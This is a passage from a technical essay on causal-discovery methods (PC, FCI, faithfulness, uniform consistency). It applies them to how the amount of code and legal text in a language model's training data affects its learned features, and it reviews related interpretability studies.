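The researcher also knows that no feature affected the amounts of data she chose before training. Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, show how to build such knowledge into PC. They sort the variables into tiers by time, which here means data groups in the first tier and features in the second, and make these changes:

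- The algorithm never holds fixed a variable that comes later than both members of a pair. It tests D1 and D2 without holding any feature fixed, since a feature can't be needed to separate them and may be a collider.
- It never creates a collider with an arrow from a feature into a data group.
- After finding the colliders, it points every remaining link between a data group and a feature towards the feature.
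- Only then does it apply the four rules. The fourth is needed only when there is outside knowledge of this kind.

If the independences are known perfectly, running the ordinary algorithm and correcting the arrows at the end gives the same graph as using the time order from the start. With real samples, the ordinary algorithm may orient a link against the order of time and derive other arrows from it before the correction. In simulations with 20 variables and 1,000 rows, Bang and colleagues found that using the order from the start recovered more of the true links, with little or no increase in the share of false ones. The gain was larger when they knew the order in more detail. The researcher has only two tiers and all her features are in the second, so she should expect a smaller gain.

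If she drew the amounts of code and legal text independently, she can also delete the link between D1 and D2 without a test.

### Recovering the graph of the running example

Suppose the features arise as follows:

F1 = 0.6 · D1 + e1

F2 = 0.5 · F1 + 0.4 · D2 + e2

D1, D2, e1 and e2 are independent normal variables with variance 1. The amounts of code and legal text are therefore measured in standard deviations from their averages, and e1 and e2 stand for everything else that differs between runs, such as the seed. The true graph is D1 → F1 → F2 ← D2.

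All the correlations follow from these equations. For instance, the covariance of D1 and F2 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the variance of F2 is 0.5² × 1.36 + 0.4² + 1 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.3/√1.5 = 0.245. With exact correlations, PC performs these tests:

| Pair | Held fixed | Correlation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, D2 | nothing | 0 | deleted |
| D2, F1 | nothing | 0 | deleted |
| D1, F1 | nothing | 0.51 | kept |
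| D1, F2 | nothing | 0.245 | kept |
| F1, F2 | nothing | 0.48 | kept |
| D2, F2 | nothing | 0.33 | kept |
| D1, F1 | F2 | 0.47 | kept |
| D1, F2 | F1 | 0 | deleted |
| F1, F2 | D1 | 0.42 | kept |
| F1, F2 | D2 | 0.50 | kept |
| D2, F2 | F1 | 0.37 | kept |

No pair now has enough other neighbours for a conditioning set of two, so the first stage ends with the skeleton D1 – F1 – F2 – D2.

The separating set of D2 and F1 is empty, so it doesn't contain F2, and F2 must be a collider (F1 → F2 ← D2). The separating set of D1 and F2 contains F1, so F1 is not a collider. Ordinary PC can't orient D1 – F1, because both directions imply the same independences. Since data precede features, the arrow must be D1 → F1, and every edge now has a direction.

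Time order gives a second reason for the arrow between the features. Once we have D1 → F1 – F2, the first of the four rules orients the remaining edge as F1 → F2. Because code has no direct effect on F2 in this example, the researcher could have found the direction by varying code alone.

### The same example with 100 runs

Now suppose she has 100 runs and tests at α = 0.01. The first-round cut-off is then 0.256, slightly above the true correlation between D1 and F2. If she repeated the experiment many times, the algorithm would delete this link in the first round about 55% of the time, before testing it with F1 held fixed.

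The skeleton is still correct, because the link between D1 and F2 would have been removed eventually. But the separating set of D1 and F2 is now empty. Since F1 isn't in it, the algorithm makes F1 a collider (D1 → F1 ← F2). It also still finds F1 → F2 ← D2, so the two results give opposite directions for the arrow between F1 and F2.

Some programs mark the conflict with a double-headed arrow, while others let the later result overwrite the earlier one. If the program keeps F2 → F1, the graph has no directed path from code to F2, even though each unit of code raises F2 by 0.3. Kalisch and Bühlmann warn that this kind of failure can happen even when the skeleton is correct, because the arrowheads are guaranteed only if every independence test was correct.

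She won't always see a conflict when the algorithm is wrong. The algorithm also misses the dependence between D2 and F2 in the first round in about 22% of repetitions. In about 12% it makes both mistakes and returns D1 → F1 ← F2 with D2 unconnected, a graph that shows no conflict but has the arrow between the features reversed. Overall, the algorithm recovers the right graph in only about a third of repetitions.

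With 400 runs, the cut-off drops to about 0.129. The algorithm then deletes the link between D1 and F2 too early in under 1% of repetitions and recovers the right graph in more than 95% of them.

A less strict significance level would help if she can't do more runs. With 100 runs, raising α to 0.1 reduces the early deletions from 55% to about 21%, but each test of two independent variables then finds a dependence 10% of the time. Kalisch and Bühlmann tried eight levels on simulated data and counted how many links they would have to add, remove or turn to correct each graph. Levels of 0.005 and 0.01 did best on average over samples of 30 to 30,000 rows, so someone with 100 runs may well do better with a higher level.

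### When more runs lead to the right graph

Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that PC is consistent, meaning that its probability of returning the right answer approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. Their theorem even covers studies that add variables as they add runs, so the number of variables *pₙ*, the graph *Gₙ* and the distribution *Pₙ* may all change with *n*. It has four conditions:

- A1: *Pₙ* is multivariate Gaussian and faithful to *Gₙ*.
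- A2: The number of variables grows no faster than some power of the number of runs: *pₙ* = O(*n*ᵃ) for some finite *a* ≥ 0.
- A3: The graph is sparse. The largest number of neighbours of any variable is *qₙ* = O(*n*¹⁻ᵇ) for some 0 < *b* ≤ 1.
- A4: Every non-zero partial correlation is at least *cₙ* in absolute value, where 1/*cₙ* = O(*n*ᵈ) for some 0 < *d* < *b*/2. No partial correlation exceeds *M* in absolute value, for some fixed *M* < 1.

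Under these conditions there are significance levels αₙ, shrinking towards zero, for which

$$P\big(\hat{G}_n(\alpha_n) = G_n^{*}\big) = 1 - O\big(\exp(-C\,n^{1-2d})\big) \to 1$$

for some constant *C* > 0. Here Ĝₙ is the graph that PC returns, and *Gₙ*\* is the partly directed graph that represents the Markov equivalence class of the true one.

The proof bounds the probability of any error by the number of tests the algorithm might perform times the largest probability of an error in one test. The number of possible tests can become very large, but the sparseness in A3 limits how fast it grows. The error probability of a single test falls roughly as exp(−C · *n* · *cₙ*²), which is fast enough to outweigh that growth. A4 needs a lower bound because if the partial correlations shrank as fast as 1/√*n*, extra runs would never make them distinguishable from noise.

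The upper bound in A4 excludes variables that others determine completely, such as D1 and D2 when code and legal text add up to a fixed total.

For a small, fixed set of variables with a fixed distribution, A2, A3 and the lower bound in A4 hold automatically. The remaining conditions are a Gaussian distribution, faithfulness and the absence of perfect correlations. The theorem also assumes that the rows are independent draws from the same distribution, as separate training runs are, and that the measured variables have no hidden common cause.

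The Gaussian condition fails if she includes a data group in some runs and leaves it out of others, because D1 then takes only two values. Bang and colleagues note that the consistency result extends to Gaussian copula data, which become jointly normal once we transform each variable separately. A rank-based version of PC can handle such data.

If a condition fails, more runs can make PC more likely to reach a wrong answer. In the earlier example of a noisy measurement of F1, the partial correlation between code and F2 was 0.12 instead of zero. With 100 runs, PC would usually fail to detect this correlation and correctly delete the link, but with about 770 runs it would wrongly keep the link as a direct effect 80% of the time.

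The theorem also doesn't help with choosing α, because the level used in the proof, αₙ = 2(1 − Φ(√*n* · *cₙ*/2)), depends on the unknown *cₙ*. In the running example, we can work out *cₙ* from the smallest non-zero partial correlation, which is about 0.087, between D1 and D2 given F2. For 400 runs, the formula then gives a significance level of 0.38, which is too high to use in practice.

Kalisch and Bühlmann also tested PC, at α = 0.05, as the number of variables grew much faster than the number of rows. With 9 variables and 50 rows, it found 61% of the true links. With 2,187 variables and 300 rows, it found about 80% and wrongly linked 0.12% of the pairs that had no true link. Because there were more than two million such pairs, even this low rate produced nearly 2,900 false links, alongside about 3,100 true ones.

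### Hidden common causes

PC makes a different error when an unmeasured variable affects two measured ones. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three measured variables. One hidden variable affects the first and second, and another affects the second and third. The first and third are then independent with nothing held fixed, so PC makes the second a collider and reports the other two as its causes, although neither affects it.

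The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm is a modification of PC that allows for any number of hidden common causes. It runs further independence tests and returns a graph whose marks claim less:

- An arrowhead at B, on the link between A and B, means that B is not a cause of A.
- A tail at A means that A is a cause of B, possibly through other variables.
- A circle means that the independences don't settle the matter.

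In the example of Colombo and colleagues, FCI correctly puts arrowheads at the second variable and circles at the other two. If a link has an arrowhead at both ends, A ↔ B, then neither variable causes the other and a hidden common cause must explain their dependence. FCI also allows for selection, such as a researcher discarding runs with poor scores, but a tail at A may then mean only that A affected which runs she kept.

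Suppose the two features don't affect each other, but an unrecorded change in the learning rate strengthens both. With nothing held fixed, D1 is then independent of F2, and D2 is independent of F1. Given that the researcher randomised the data, FCI correctly returns D1 → F1 ↔ F2 ← D2.

PC mistakenly finds these same independences in many of the 100-run experiments. FCI would then report a hidden common cause that doesn't exist and rule out the real arrow from F1 to F2, so allowing for hidden causes doesn't prevent errors caused by having too few runs.

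With enough runs, and assuming faithfulness, FCI can show both that one feature affects another and that no hidden variable confounds the two. In the original example, D1 and F2 are dependent, but independent given F1. If F2 affected F1, or if the features shared only a hidden cause, F1 would be a collider and D1 and F2 would be unconditionally independent. So F1 must affect F2. If the features also shared a hidden cause, D1 and F2 would be dependent given F1, so there is no such cause.

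FCI can be slow for large graphs. Colombo and colleagues propose a faster version, RFCI, whose tests condition on fewer variables, and prove that both algorithms are consistent for sparse graphs. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) combines FCI with a known time order of the variables, and notes that it is not known in general whether the existing rules find every arrowhead that such an order implies. They are known to do so in some special cases.

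### Why no fixed number of runs is always enough

Consistency as defined so far is only a promise about the limit. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, distinguish two versions of it. Let errₙ(P) be the probability that a method gives a wrong answer from *n* runs when the true distribution is P. A method may also answer "no conclusion", which doesn't count as an error. It is pointwise consistent if

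$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \text{err}_n(P) = 0 \quad \text{for every } P$$

and uniformly consistent if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \sup_{P}\, \text{err}_n(P) = 0$$

In a test for whether an effect exists, uniform consistency counts a missed effect as an error only if the effect exceeds some chosen size. It lets us choose a number of runs that keeps the probability of error below, say, 5% whatever the true distribution P is. If the test is only pointwise consistent, the number of runs needed depends on P, which is what we are trying to find out.

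Robins and colleagues proved that if there may be hidden common causes, faithfulness allows pointwise consistent tests of a causal effect but no uniformly consistent ones. Their example is about smoking and disease, but its numbers work equally well for two features and a hidden variable L:

F1 = 0.9 · L + e1

F2 = 0.72 · F1 − 0.8 · L + e2

All three variables have variance 1. F1 has a large effect on F2, but their correlation is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation but allows near-cancellation. If we change −0.8 to −0.79, the correlation is 0.009, and detecting it with 80% probability at α = 0.01 takes about 144,000 runs. At −0.799, it takes over 14 million. For any number of runs, some faithful distribution with an effect of 0.72 will look like one with no effect.

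Zhang and Spirtes (2012) point out in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* that uniform consistency can fail even without hidden causes if we don't know the order of the variables in time, as with two features of the same model. Uniform consistency returns if we assume strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence implied by the graph to exceed a threshold λ. The lower bound in Kalisch and Bühlmann's A4 plays the same role.

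Zhang and Spirtes also consider a milder assumption, that a small partial correlation always indicates a small direct effect. This allows weak arrows, and a weak arrow can make a strong one impossible to orient. If code and legal text both had only faint effects on the features, F1 and F2 might be strongly linked, but the researcher could not tell which affects the other. Under this assumption, the algorithm therefore has to return "no conclusion" whenever an arrow it relies on is too weak.

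Knowing the full order of the variables would remove the difficulty. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) shows this for three variables without hidden causes. If the order is known to be X1, X2, X3, one test for each pair determines whether there is an arrow between them, and cancellations between routes no longer matter. The researcher knows that the training data come before the features, but not how the features are ordered among themselves.

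Randomisation helps her more because, as Robins and colleagues note, uniformly consistent tests of a causal effect exist for randomised experiments. So if she asks only whether code has a total effect on F2, she can work out in advance how many runs she needs to detect an effect of a given size. But she has to rely on faithfulness if she asks whether the effect is direct, or which feature affects which.

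### How many runs, and what they cost

For a single Fisher test at α = 0.01, the number of runs that detects a true partial correlation with 80% probability is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{2.576 + 0.842}{z}\right)^2 + |Z| + 3$$

where *z* is now the transformed value of the true partial correlation. With one variable held fixed this gives:

| Partial correlation | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 130 |
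| 0.2 | 290 |
| 0.1 | 1,160 |
| 0.05 | 4,700 |

Halving the partial correlation roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures are for a single test, and a graph is correct only if every test it depends on is correct.

If the roughly 750 chip-days of pretraining by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen produced 100 models, then training 4,700 would take about 35,000 chip-days, or five weeks on a thousand chips. A large company could do this, but most researchers could not. It would give adequate statistical power to detect one weak link in models that are small by current standards.

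Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model a tenth of the size trained on a tenth of the text needs about a hundredth as much. But a model that small may never learn the feature in question, or may learn it from different data.

She can also learn more from each run by varying the data more widely. In the running example, detecting the total effect of code on F2 with 80% probability takes about 190 runs. If she doubles the standard deviation of the amount of code, the correlation rises from 0.245 to 0.45 and she needs about 53 runs. This assumes that the effect stays linear over the wider range, which becomes less likely as the range widens.

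## What graphs learned from a single trained model can show

Nobody seems to have published the experiment described so far. Three searches of the preprint site arXiv found no study that runs PC from training data to learned features, though they would have missed work published only elsewhere. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the link between causal discovery and AI interpretability "an emerging frontier". Most related work learns a graph from one trained model, using one row of data per input.

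### The nearest work on training data

The closest experiment that does vary the training data starts from a known causal graph. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained language models on strings from probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that produce text by moving at random between a few states. They treated each state or move as a task and studied how its frequency in the training data affects how well a model learns it.

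One study used text generated by automata to measure how a model's performance on a task depends on how often the task occurs in the training data. In the first method, the researchers sampled many automata, let each produce text in its natural proportions, and plotted performance against the number of occurrences. In the second, they set the number of occurrences to a chosen value regardless of the automaton. The two methods gave different curves, and the trend reversed for a varied set of automata with dozens of states. Automata that rarely produce a task tend to differ in other ways that affect how well models learn it. Comparing existing corpora that happen to contain much or little code can mislead for the same reason.

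The graph in this study has arrows from the automaton to the dataset, from the dataset to the trained model, and from both the model and the automaton to the performance score. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues could write it down because they had built the whole pipeline. Their results support randomising the amounts of code and legal text, but the study measured performance rather than internal features, so it could not look for arrows between features.

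### What sways an image classifier

In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) applied FCI, the version of PC that allows for hidden common causes, to tables with one row per image. The columns are a trained classifier's prediction and properties that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing. The only background knowledge they gave the algorithm was that the prediction can't affect the image.

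They first tested this on artificial images. Each could contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) and a rectangle (R), and only two of these affected the label Y:

$$P(Y=1) = \sigma(-0.5 + 2.5\,V + 1.75\,C)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely, and images with a horizontal bar were less likely to have a vertical one. A network trained on 5,000 of these images predicted the label with 81% accuracy. The researchers then left the circle out of the table, as if no one had recorded it.

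Rectangles were still correlated with the network's predictions, because circles made both more likely. FCI correctly reported this hidden common cause as R ↔ prediction. It found that H and the prediction are independent when V is held fixed, although both are linked to R. Since R was not needed to separate them, it must be a collider, so R does not cause the prediction. The prediction can't cause R either, so something unmeasured must affect both. FCI marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the prediction but could not rule out a hidden common cause of the two.

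Sani and colleagues then studied two classifiers of real images, where they didn't know the true graph. The first sorted 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often it identified each of 26 properties as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were identified most often. The second classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy. Of seven findings from radiologists' reports, those most often identified as causes or possible causes were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lung).

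These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they include "possible causes", whose association with the prediction might be entirely due to a hidden common cause. The X-ray data have a further problem, because the researchers compared 120 pneumonia images with 119 images whose reports listed no findings. All seven findings were therefore absent from every comparison image, so any finding common in pneumonia patients would be associated with the predictions of a reasonably accurate classifier, regardless of which image features it used. As a better check, Sani and colleagues suggest editing an X-ray to show an effusion and seeing whether the prediction changes. They expected image generators to make this practical soon.

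### When hidden common causes can be ruled out

A classifier's prediction depends only on its inputs, so if the table contains all of them, no hidden variable can affect both an input and the prediction. In *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, Chen and Bhatia (2024) prove that an input is then a direct cause of the prediction if and only if the two are dependent given all the other inputs. The result requires every combination of input values to have a positive probability.

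Testing this directly takes too much data. With 100 other inputs that can each take two values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to hold fixed. Chen and Bhatia therefore look for the smallest set of inputs that makes the prediction independent of all the rest, known as its Markov boundary. They prove that this set is unique and consists of exactly the direct causes under either of two assumptions:

- Canonicalness: some causal graph, not necessarily the true one, implies exactly the independences in the data.
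- Weak faithfulness: the prediction depends on each of its direct causes, whichever other inputs we hold fixed.

The algorithms were evaluated on samples from random causal models with 100 variables, not on trained neural networks. One contribution is a rule for skipping unnecessary tests, which halved the running time in the best cases.

The method is hard to use with properties that people can name, because a list of them is rarely complete. Suppose the network in the artificial-image example has learned the true rule, but the circle is left out of the list. Rectangles are then statistically dependent on the prediction through the missing circle. Horizontal bars are too once we condition on rectangles, because the rectangle is a collider between the horizontal bar and the circle. By Chen and Bhatia's criterion, all three remaining shapes would count as direct causes, though only the vertical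 bar is one. A table of raw pixels would satisfy their assumption about hidden causes, but naming individual pixels as direct causes isn't a useful explanation.

Whichever algorithm is used, the graph can describe the model only if the outcome column contains the model's predictions. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) runs FCI on Titanic passenger data and medical data on diabetes, with actual survival and diagnosis as the outcomes, so the graphs would be the same for any model trained on these data, or if no model were trained. Salgado and colleagues call their explanations plausible hypotheses and say that stronger claims would need interventions or data with a known causal graph.

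### What a network uses as it trains

Conditional-independence tests can also track how a network changes during training. In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network's prediction depends on a property of the image once the true label is known. They held the label fixed because a property that correlates with the label will also correlate with accurate predictions, even if the network ignores the property. They applied three tests that can detect nonlinear relationships and used the majority result.

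The method worked as intended on a task where only two of 100 inputs mattered. An untrained network's predictions depended on 26 inputs. After some training, when the network was about as accurate as a linear classifier, they depended on three, and later only on the two that mattered. But on images of handwritten digits, one of the three tests indicated that the network was using nearly every property throughout training, which the researchers regard as a failure of that test.

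The main experiment used more than 33,000 images of skin lesions to train two networks, one from scratch and one already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. After every batch of training data, the researchers tested which of 12 properties each network was using. After about 200 batches, both networks settled on using about 60% of the properties, including the lesion's colour and four known sources of bias: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and coloured patches in the picture. But the pre-trained network relied more on irregular borders, while the other used small structures that dermatologists look for under magnification. A second network trained from scratch gave very similar results to the first.

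Both networks also appeared to use each image's number in the archive, which isn't visible in the image. The numbers are consecutive, so an image's number indicates which collection it came from, and the networks could presumably recognise the collection from how the image looks. Penzel and colleagues therefore say that their method shows whether information in a property reaches the prediction, not whether changing the property would change the prediction.

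The contrast between the skin-lesion networks is some evidence of an effect of training data, but only because there are several networks to compare. This experiment would add three rows to the table of training runs, one with ImageNet and two without. We can't tell from it whether the ImageNet photographs themselves mattered or whether pre-training on almost any images would have had the same effect.

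The properties a model uses can change without any change in its training data. *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) applied the same tests to a classifier that judges from drone images whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. Its predictions depended on the size of the head, as they should, but also on the date of the image. After predictions that seemed unreliable were reversed, the tests no longer detected a dependence on the date, even though the network and its training data were the same. With only 194 test images, however, the tests may have missed a weak dependence.

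### Graphs over the words of one input

In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) apply constraint-based methods to a model's internal calculations, learning a separate graph for each text with its words as the variables. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, contain attention layers that assign weights to how much each word draws on each of the others. The researchers call the matrix of weights in the last attention layer **A** and take **AA**ᵀ as the covariance matrix of the words. They calculate partial correlations from it and pass them to an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes.

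They used these graphs to find small sets of words that explain why a model judged a film review positive or negative. For reviews of 60 tokens, their sets averaged 3.5 words, compared with 13.1 for a search that used the attention weights directly and 6.4 for an improved version of that search. However, a small set of words can still be the wrong explanation, and interpreting the graph causally requires assuming that a linear causal model generated each text. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) extends the idea to GPT models and likewise assumes a different causal structure for every sequence. Because each graph describes a single text, neither method produces one graph across texts that could include a feature such as F1.

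### Graphs over a model's features

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) describe the method that comes closest to producing a graph of learned features in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*. They recorded the activations of GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter language model, on three sets of 300 reasoning questions. For each set, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 units on activations from layer 12, averaged over the words of the question, and kept the 64 most often active units.

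They looked for a matrix of weights **W** such that **CW** ≈ **C**, where **C** is the table of activations, with one row per question and one column per unit. Each unit is then approximately a weighted sum of the others. Penalties kept most weights near zero and discouraged cycles. This method, which does not use PC or any other independence test, produced graphs with between 226 and 260 arrows.

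To check the graphs, they introduced a "causal fidelity score". They calculate the effect of switching off unit *i* as

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}_i}\Big\|\,[\mathbf{CW}]_{j}\big|_{c_i=0} - [\mathbf{CW}]_{j}\Big\|_1$$

where 𝒟ᵢ contains the units to which *i* has an arrow with a weight above 0.01, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all questions. The score divides this effect for a unit with many outgoing arrows by the effect for a random unit, and averages over 20 such pairs. It came to 5.65, compared with 1.03 when they chose both units at random.

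The formula shows that the intervention takes place in the fitted equations and not in GPT-2. Column *j* of **CW** is the sum of every unit's activation times its weight on *j*. Setting unit *i* to zero removes one term from that sum, *cᵢWᵢⱼ*. Since activations are never negative, the effect reduces to

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_{n} c_{ni}\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}_i} W_{ij}$$

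which is the unit's total activation over all questions *n* times its average outgoing weight. Both numbers are known as soon as the equations have been fitted, so the "intervention" adds no information. If two units respond to the same topic and the fit puts an arrow between them, the score will count this as a causal effect even if neither affects the other.

None of these units can affect another while GPT-2 processes a question, because they all come from layer 12 and activations at one layer influence only later layers. The arrows can therefore show only which features vary together. Some of that dependence may be artificial, since the autoencoder forces exactly 13 units to be active on each question.

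The high score has a simpler explanation. A random unit often has no outgoing arrows, so its effect is zero. The formula replaces very small effects with 0.001 before dividing by them, and caps the ratio at 10. Suppose half of the random units have no outgoing arrows and give a ratio of 10, while the rest are on average as influential as the selected units and give a ratio of 1. The score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, close to the published figure. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap for this reason, and suggest choosing only random units that have outgoing arrows. They interpret the reported score as a lower bound because of the cap, but a lower bound on effects in the fitted equations isn't evidence about GPT-2. It's also unclear how they obtained 1.03 for the random baseline, because pairs of random units would often reach the cap too.

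A real test requires changing the model's activations and then running the rest of the model. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers linked autoencoder units in neighbouring layers if the two units' activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the words of a prompt, then removed units that are active in many unrelated contexts. The remaining connected groups seemed to represent particular countries, words or relations, such as "capital city".

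They then switched off one group and amplified another while the model was answering. When they replaced the group for China with the one for Nigeria, the model answered "English" to a question about China's language. Replacing one country with another produced the expected answer 96% of the time on average, but the same procedure worked only 48% of the time for verbs. The experiment shows that many of these groups affect the model's answers, but it doesn't test the individual links within a group, which are only correlations directed from earlier layers to later ones.

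### What a single model leaves out

Graphs like these can suggest which properties a model uses and which of its features vary together. By intervening inside the model, researchers can also find out which features affect its answers. But the graphs can't show which training data produced a feature, because the training data are the same in every row.

The work can still help a researcher choose what to measure in her table of training runs. For example, if switching off F2 doesn't change how the model reads contracts, she may have chosen the wrong feature to track.

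An arrow between two features may point one way across training runs and the other way inside the finished model. Suppose F1, a feature that tracks brackets, is in layer 5 and F2 is in layer 20. When the model reads a text, F1 can affect F2 but not the reverse. During training, though, the gradients that adjust layer 5 pass back through layer 20, so the early layers learn what the later ones can use. More legal text in the training data might strengthen F2 first, which could make bracket-tracking more useful and so strengthen F1. The arrow across training runs would then be F2 → F1, even though the finished model calculates F2 from F1.

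## When effects cancel or are too weak to detect

Suppose the arrow across training runs does point from F2 to F1, and that models which track defined terms (F2) more strongly track brackets (F1) less strongly, perhaps because the two features compete for room in the network. Code also strengthens both features directly. Write D for the amount of code, and let D, e1 and e2 be independent normal variables with variance 1:

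F2 = 0.8 · D + e2

F1 = 0.4 · D − 0.5 · F2 + e1

One more unit of code raises F1 by 0.4 directly. It also raises F2 by 0.8, which lowers F1 by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The two effects cancel, so D and F1 are uncorrelated even though code acts on F1 directly.

PC tests D and F1 with nothing held fixed, finds no correlation and deletes the link. It keeps the other two links because D and F2 correlate at 0.62, F1 and F2 correlate at −0.35, and neither dependence disappears when the third variable is held fixed. Because it separated D and F1 without holding F2 fixed, it makes F2 a collider and returns D → F2 ← F1. This graph omits the direct effect of code on F1 and reverses the arrow between the features.

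Telling the algorithm that data precede features doesn't help, because the wrong graph respects that order. More runs don't help either. Consider a rival process in which code has no effect on F1 at all:

F2 = 0.8 · D − 0.4 · F1 + e

If F1 has variance 1.25 and is independent of D, and e has variance 0.8, the three variables have the same joint distribution as before. Faithfulness is the only basis for choosing between the two processes, and here it leads to the wrong choice.

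Both graphs correctly imply that changing the amount of code will not change F1. But if the researcher weakens F2 by some other means, F1 will rise by 0.5 for each unit that F2 falls. If she removes code while other data keep F2 strong, F1 will fall. PC's graph wrongly implies that F1 will not change in either case.

### Why near-cancellations matter

Exact cancellations like this one make up a set of measure zero. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) point out in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* that anyone whose beliefs about the coefficients follow a continuous distribution must give unfaithfulness a prior probability of zero.

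But PC also deletes links whose correlations are small but not zero. If the direct effect is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the total effect of code on F1 is 0.05 and the correlation is 0.045, which takes about 5,850 runs to detect at a significance level of 0.01 with 80% power. The partial correlation of D and F1 given F2, which reflects the direct effect, is 0.33 and takes only about 100 runs to detect. However, PC seldom reaches that test. With 1,000 runs, it deletes the link in its first round about 88% of the time.

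So PC can fail over a range of values, not just at a single point. With 1,000 runs, it will probably delete the link if the direct effect is between 0.31 and 0.49. With 100 runs, the range is 0.10 to 0.70.

### Strong faithfulness

Strong faithfulness rules out such near-cancellations by assumption. Formally, a Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, for every pair X and Y and every set Z of other variables,

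$$|\rho_{XY|Z}| \le \lambda \quad \text{if and only if } Z \text{ d-separates } X \text{ and } Y$$

PC doesn't need the whole of this assumption, so Uhler and colleagues also define a restricted version with two requirements:

- If X and Y are directly linked, their partial correlation exceeds λ in absolute value whichever variables we hold fixed, up to as many as the best-connected variable has neighbours.
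- If X and Y are not linked but share a neighbour, their partial correlation exceeds λ in absolute value given any set that doesn't d-separate them.

They argue that PC essentially needs both requirements to be reliable. A more cautious variant, which leaves doubtful arrows undirected, needs only the first.

To see how demanding these assumptions are, Uhler and colleagues treat the coefficients as coordinates. In the cancellation example, call the effect of D on F2 *a*, the direct effect of D on F1 *b*, and the effect of F2 on F1 *c*. All three variables are linked, so the graph implies no independences, and each of the six possible ones would be a coincidence:

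| Pair | Held fixed | Independent when |
|---|---|---|
| D, F2 | nothing | a = 0 |
| D, F1 | nothing | b + ac = 0 |
| F2, F1 | nothing | a²c + ab + c = 0 |
| D, F2 | F1 | a = bc |
| D, F1 | F2 | b = 0 |
| F2, F1 | D | c = 0 |

If each of the three coefficients lies between −1 and 1, the possible models fill a cube, and each equation defines a surface in this cube. Three of the surfaces are flat and correspond to missing arrows, while the other three are curved and correspond to cancellations. The surfaces have zero volume, which is the measure-zero defence in geometric terms. Strong faithfulness also excludes a layer of positive volume around each surface.

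With more variables, there are more surfaces, and they are usually more sharply curved. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets, so up to 11,520 partial correlations have to stay away from zero.

### How often random graphs violate it

Uhler and colleagues generated 10,000 random graphs for each combination of size and density, and drew every coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1. They then checked whether the smallest non-zero partial correlation was below λ. For ten variables with two neighbours each on average, they found:

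| λ | Share of graphs in violation | Runs needed to detect a correlation of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | 1,160 |
| 0.01 | about 0.9 | 117,000 |
| 0.001 | about 0.7 | 11.7 million |

The last column comes from the earlier power formula. Most of these small, sparse graphs would contain a dependence that a single test could easily miss, even with over ten million runs.

A violation doesn't always make PC fail. In the running example with two data groups, detecting the partial correlation between D1 and D2 given F2 takes about 1,500 runs. But PC usually recovers that graph with 400, because it removes the link between D1 and D2 in the first round and never tests them given F2. So the shares in the table overstate how often PC would return a wrong graph. The shares fell slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only violations involving directly linked variables.

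They also derived lower bounds on the share of coefficient values that violate strong faithfulness, for graphs of three shapes with *p* variables. The simplest is a tree, in which every variable except the root has exactly one direct cause. Nothing can cancel in a tree, because only one path joins any two variables, so the only danger is a weak arrow. A uniformly drawn coefficient is smaller than λ with probability λ, and a tree has *p* − 1 arrows, so the bound is 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1). At λ = 0.01 this comes to 0.63 for 100 variables. Ten variables give:

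| Shape | Lower bound | At p = 10, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1) | 0.09 |
| Links forming one ring | 1 − (1 − λ)^(p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2) | 0.37 |
| One source acting through p − 2 features on one behaviour | 1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)) | over 0.9999 |

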